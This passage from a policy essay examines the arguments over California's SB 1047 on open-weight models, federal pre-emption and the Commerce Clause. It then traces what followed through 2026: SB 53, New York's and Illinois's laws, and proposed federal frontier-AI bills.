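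A court would then have had to decide whether publishing the weights was careless. The safeguards would have mattered little, since anyone could remove them so cheaply. The court would have needed to know what the model could do without them, and how much that added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. To find out, it would have had to rely on the evaluations that Lofgren called underdeveloped.

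Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (July 2024) also argued that a model might help many more people defend computer systems than attack them, but that it was unclear whether a court would count those benefits in the developer's favor. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise Meta not to publish the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the article with the supporters' answer: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." This is persuasive if the model is dangerous, but less persuasive if the company holds back a harmless model because it can't prove that it's harmless.

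### How startups could have lost models

Most startups faced only this indirect risk. Lofgren observed that small companies had access to advanced models largely because bigger ones gave them away. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 fell below the bill's compute threshold, but a successor might have crossed it. Understanding AI predicted a market with strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

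This was the most convincing part of the startups' case, and people who shared the bill's aims made the same argument. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or host open software and models, told Wiener they supported responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Lofgren also cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring the risks.

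The shutdown rule was a weaker reason for concern. Lofgren warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But the developer would have had no control over a startup running downloaded weights on its own machines, and the committee had intended the June wording to let developers build the shutdown into hardware instead of the model. Startups renting access to a closed model were more exposed, and a16z warned that they might suddenly lose access after a court order. In that respect, the rule gave startups a reason to prefer open models.

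### Tests and open models after the veto

Lawmakers passed SB 53 before there were agreed safety tests. According to the California State Senate, it turned developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. This approach was closer to Anthropic's proposal than to SB 1047, and it suggests that even SB 1047's author no longer wanted release to depend on a standard of adequacy that courts would have to work out. By late 2026, developers and government institutes were testing frontier models far more than in 2024, but they still had no agreed test that could establish that a model was safe to release. The opponents' premise that such standards did not exist has held up well, but their implied remedy of waiting for the science to settle looks worse, since it remained unsettled two years later and models had become much more capable.

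The prediction about open models is harder to judge. In Government Technology's *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*, the investor Vinod Khosla reported a warning from the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica that if the bill became law, Americans would get their leading open-source software from "foreign nations". Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese anyway, so that result did not require SB 1047. Because the bill never took effect, it is unclear whether it would have made this happen sooner.

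American companies were still arguing over open weights in the summer of 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July, organized by Microsoft, whose 235 signers included Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator. The signers argued that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that open models let outsiders find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days later. He warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

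## The argument that California should wait for federal rules

Many opponents of SB 1047 thought California was the wrong government to regulate frontier AI. They argued that the largest models affect the whole country, that federal agencies were already working on them, and that a detailed state law would conflict with that work. They also warned that other states might then pass different laws or copy California's mistakes.

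The trade coalition made this case at length in its 8 May letter, which TechNet signed and SIIA published. President Biden's 2023 executive order already required companies training the riskiest models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. Federal agencies were also considering identity checks for cloud customers, and NIST was writing guidance on testing. SB 1047 addressed many of the same matters with different definitions, and the spring version of the bill would have let the Frontier Model Division develop its own tests. The coalition wanted national and international standards to take priority over the division's.

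By August, the coalition could point to draft guidance that NIST's AI Safety Institute had released in July. The California Chamber of Commerce cited it in its floor alert to argue that "the federal government IS acting". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) asked for uniform rules "across the nation and globally", arguing that small teams can least afford to comply with several sets. However, its 6 August letter was out of date, because it still quoted a duty to rule out any "hazardous capability". Legislators had removed that duty in June.

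OpenAI (2024) based its opposition mainly on this argument. In a 21 August letter to Wiener, it said that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, and that states would dilute scarce expertise if they competed with federal agencies for staff. It proposed leaving issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. It also compared AI to the telephone, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The comparison is awkward because state utility commissions have regulated local telephone service for more than a century.

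Midha, the a16z partner, was more worried about precedent, and warned that other states would follow California if the bill passed.

### What waiting would have meant

NIST writes guidance that companies can ignore. The executive order required companies to report on their models but not to make them safe. OpenAI's letter endorsed three bills in Congress: one to back the AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research computing and one to fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model. Waiting for federal rules therefore meant relying on voluntary commitments until Congress passed a stronger law.

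SB 1047 also seems unlikely to have conflicted with NIST's guidance after June, when the bill stopped requiring developers to follow that guidance. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) cited the same July draft that the Chamber cited, but as evidence that standards were emerging and that the bill could evolve with them. A conflict was more likely over audits, because California's Government Operations Agency could have written auditing rules that differed from later federal ones.

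Wiener's main reply was that Congress would not act. He wrote that, apart from the TikTok law, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had therefore stepped in on privacy, social media and net neutrality.

### How a state law can hold back a federal one

If SB 1047 had become law, Congress could have replaced any bad rule in it at any time. Under federal pre-emption, a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether.

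The risk of lock-in was therefore political. Companies might have built their compliance departments around California's rules and then resisted any change. Congress might have felt less urgency once the largest state had acted, or other states might have copied the bill until its approach became too familiar to replace. The 2024 letters said that SB 1047 would undermine federal efforts but offered little evidence for any of these mechanisms.

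### The Commerce Clause objection

The investors at a16z also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states have limited power to regulate that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. a16z called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks.

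The firm correctly cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to show that a majority of the Supreme Court still supported this balancing test. It did not mention that the court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. A developer challenging SB 1047 would have had to persuade a court that preventing mass casualties was worth almost nothing to Californians. The existing criminal laws don't establish that, because they punish the attacker and require nothing of the company that built the model.

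a16z's second constitutional argument was about territory. A state may generally legislate only for people and conduct within its borders, and a16z complained that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California before the duties applied. But it went on to say that the bill would not regulate developers outside the state, so they could avoid it "by moving out of state".

a16z's constitutional objection that SB 1047 would burden interstate commerce and its warning that companies would leave California could not both hold in full. If the law reached a developer in Texas, moving there would have been pointless. If it applied only within California, companies could have escaped it by leaving, but it would have burdened interstate commerce less. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and they had some excuse here because the bill did not specify whether it covered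 out-of-state developers.

### Would companies have left?

Wiener answered that the duties depended on doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. A company would have had to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid them. He added that opponents had wrongly predicted that companies would leave before, including when California passed its privacy law in 2018.

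a16z replied with examples of companies that had moved, such as Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. NVCA warned that "even a slight migration" of startups could hurt a state budget that depends heavily on capital gains taxes. But those moves had many causes, and on Wiener's reading a new headquarters would not have changed a company's duties.

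Withholding products was the more realistic threat. a16z pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. The EU is a much larger market than California, so a developer might well have withheld a model from Californians too, at least for a while.

SB 53 has since provided a weak test of these predictions. OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that by September 2026 the company was asking the state to toughen a law it had once fought. But SB 53's duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, so this doesn't show how companies would have responded to the earlier bill.

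### What happened to the federal work

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto. This ended the reporting duties that the coalition had cited. That June, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers' participation in its testing remained voluntary.

The opponents knew in August 2024 that the next president, whoever won the election, could cancel an executive order. That made an order a poor substitute for legislation.

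Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had written any rules of its own. Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* recounts that their proposed ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation failed in 2025, when the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The venture capital firm a16z had made the same objection in 2024. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force.

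Federal policy changed again in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking ability. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House had gone further and given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

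As of 4 December 2026, no federal law regulates frontier AI safety, so Wiener's forecast of federal inaction has held for more than two years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### What the states passed instead

Newsom did not accept the argument for waiting. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to rest on evidence. On the same day, he asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to help design workable rules (Governor of California, 2024). A state government thus organized the expert review that opponents had wanted. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's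 office, the group's final report of June 2025 endorsed no specific bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify".

SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, put much of the report into law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report on each new model it releases. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not set a standard that a model has to meet.

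| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required while the developer controls it | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of computing cost, so over $10 million for a newly trained model | $1 million |

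SB 53 also addressed the patchwork complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules as satisfying the state's requirements if they are at least as strict. The law also overrides local regulation of frontier models, so California cities can't add to the patchwork.

New York and Illinois followed. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

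The three laws differ but don't obviously contradict one another. A company can satisfy the 15-day deadline by meeting the 72-hour one, and can write one framework for all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The state laws have added paperwork but have not so far created the conflicting standards the coalition predicted.

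### The opponents' later positions

The industry divided over SB 53, as it had over SB 1047. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI did not endorse it. Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, but acknowledged that it had improved. Most of the objections the committee quoted from their joint letter concerned details, such as the deadline for reporting incidents and the lack of a 60-day period to correct violations. The groups also repeated their 2024 argument that small companies can build risky models.

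The largest opponents put more effort into Washington. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), Meta, Google, OpenAI and a16z were pressing for a federal law to block state rules. Meta and a16z had just pledged $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey of the firm's investments, says a16z successfully pushed for the December 2025 order against state laws.

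Preferring one national standard is consistent with what these companies wrote in 2024. The ten-year ban was a different policy, because it would have blocked state laws before a national standard existed, leaving no rules in force.

OpenAI's position is the hardest to summarize. Stan reports that the company has asked for both mandatory federal rules and a tougher state law, and that its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to the states "reverse federalism". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC campaigning for a national framework that would override state rules. Stan explains this by arguing that the company cares less about which government acts than about who writes the rules. This may be too cynical, but it fits the record better than a settled belief that AI safety is a federal matter would.

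### Whether state laws held Congress back

State action does not appear to have made Congress complacent. For a year after the veto, neither California nor Congress enacted a frontier safety law. State laws later gave federal sponsors a reason to legislate. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, its sponsors promised uniform standards that would avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

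State laws did complicate the bargaining. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would have displaced so much state law. This is the best evidence for the coalition's warning, since existing state laws gave safety advocates a reason to oppose a fairly good federal bill. But the sponsors could have fixed the problem by removing the three-year block.

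Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum in her revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that neither it nor the other two main proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Those provisions are stricter than SB 53, so California's lighter law has not limited what Congress is willing to consider.

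The prediction that California's rules would spread has held up best. Newsom encouraged this in his signing message for SB 53, which described the law as a chance to offer "a blueprint" beyond the state's borders. ArcaMax reported that the June federal draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold and also required companies to publish safety frameworks. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the amended law caps them at $1 million, the same as California's. If New York was following California, doing so weakened its law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states might have copied its release ban and audits instead, so Midha was right to treat the decision as more than a local one.

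Copying has not stopped states from revising their rules, however. Illinois added an audit requirement, and in September 2026 Newsom signed bills backed by OpenAI and Anthropic that also require audits, according to *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom then ordered state agencies to draft further rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

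The resulting recommendations, published in November, go beyond SB 1047. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists baseline safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order emergency shutdowns. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on these proposals from January 2027. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt them too, or at least to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling".
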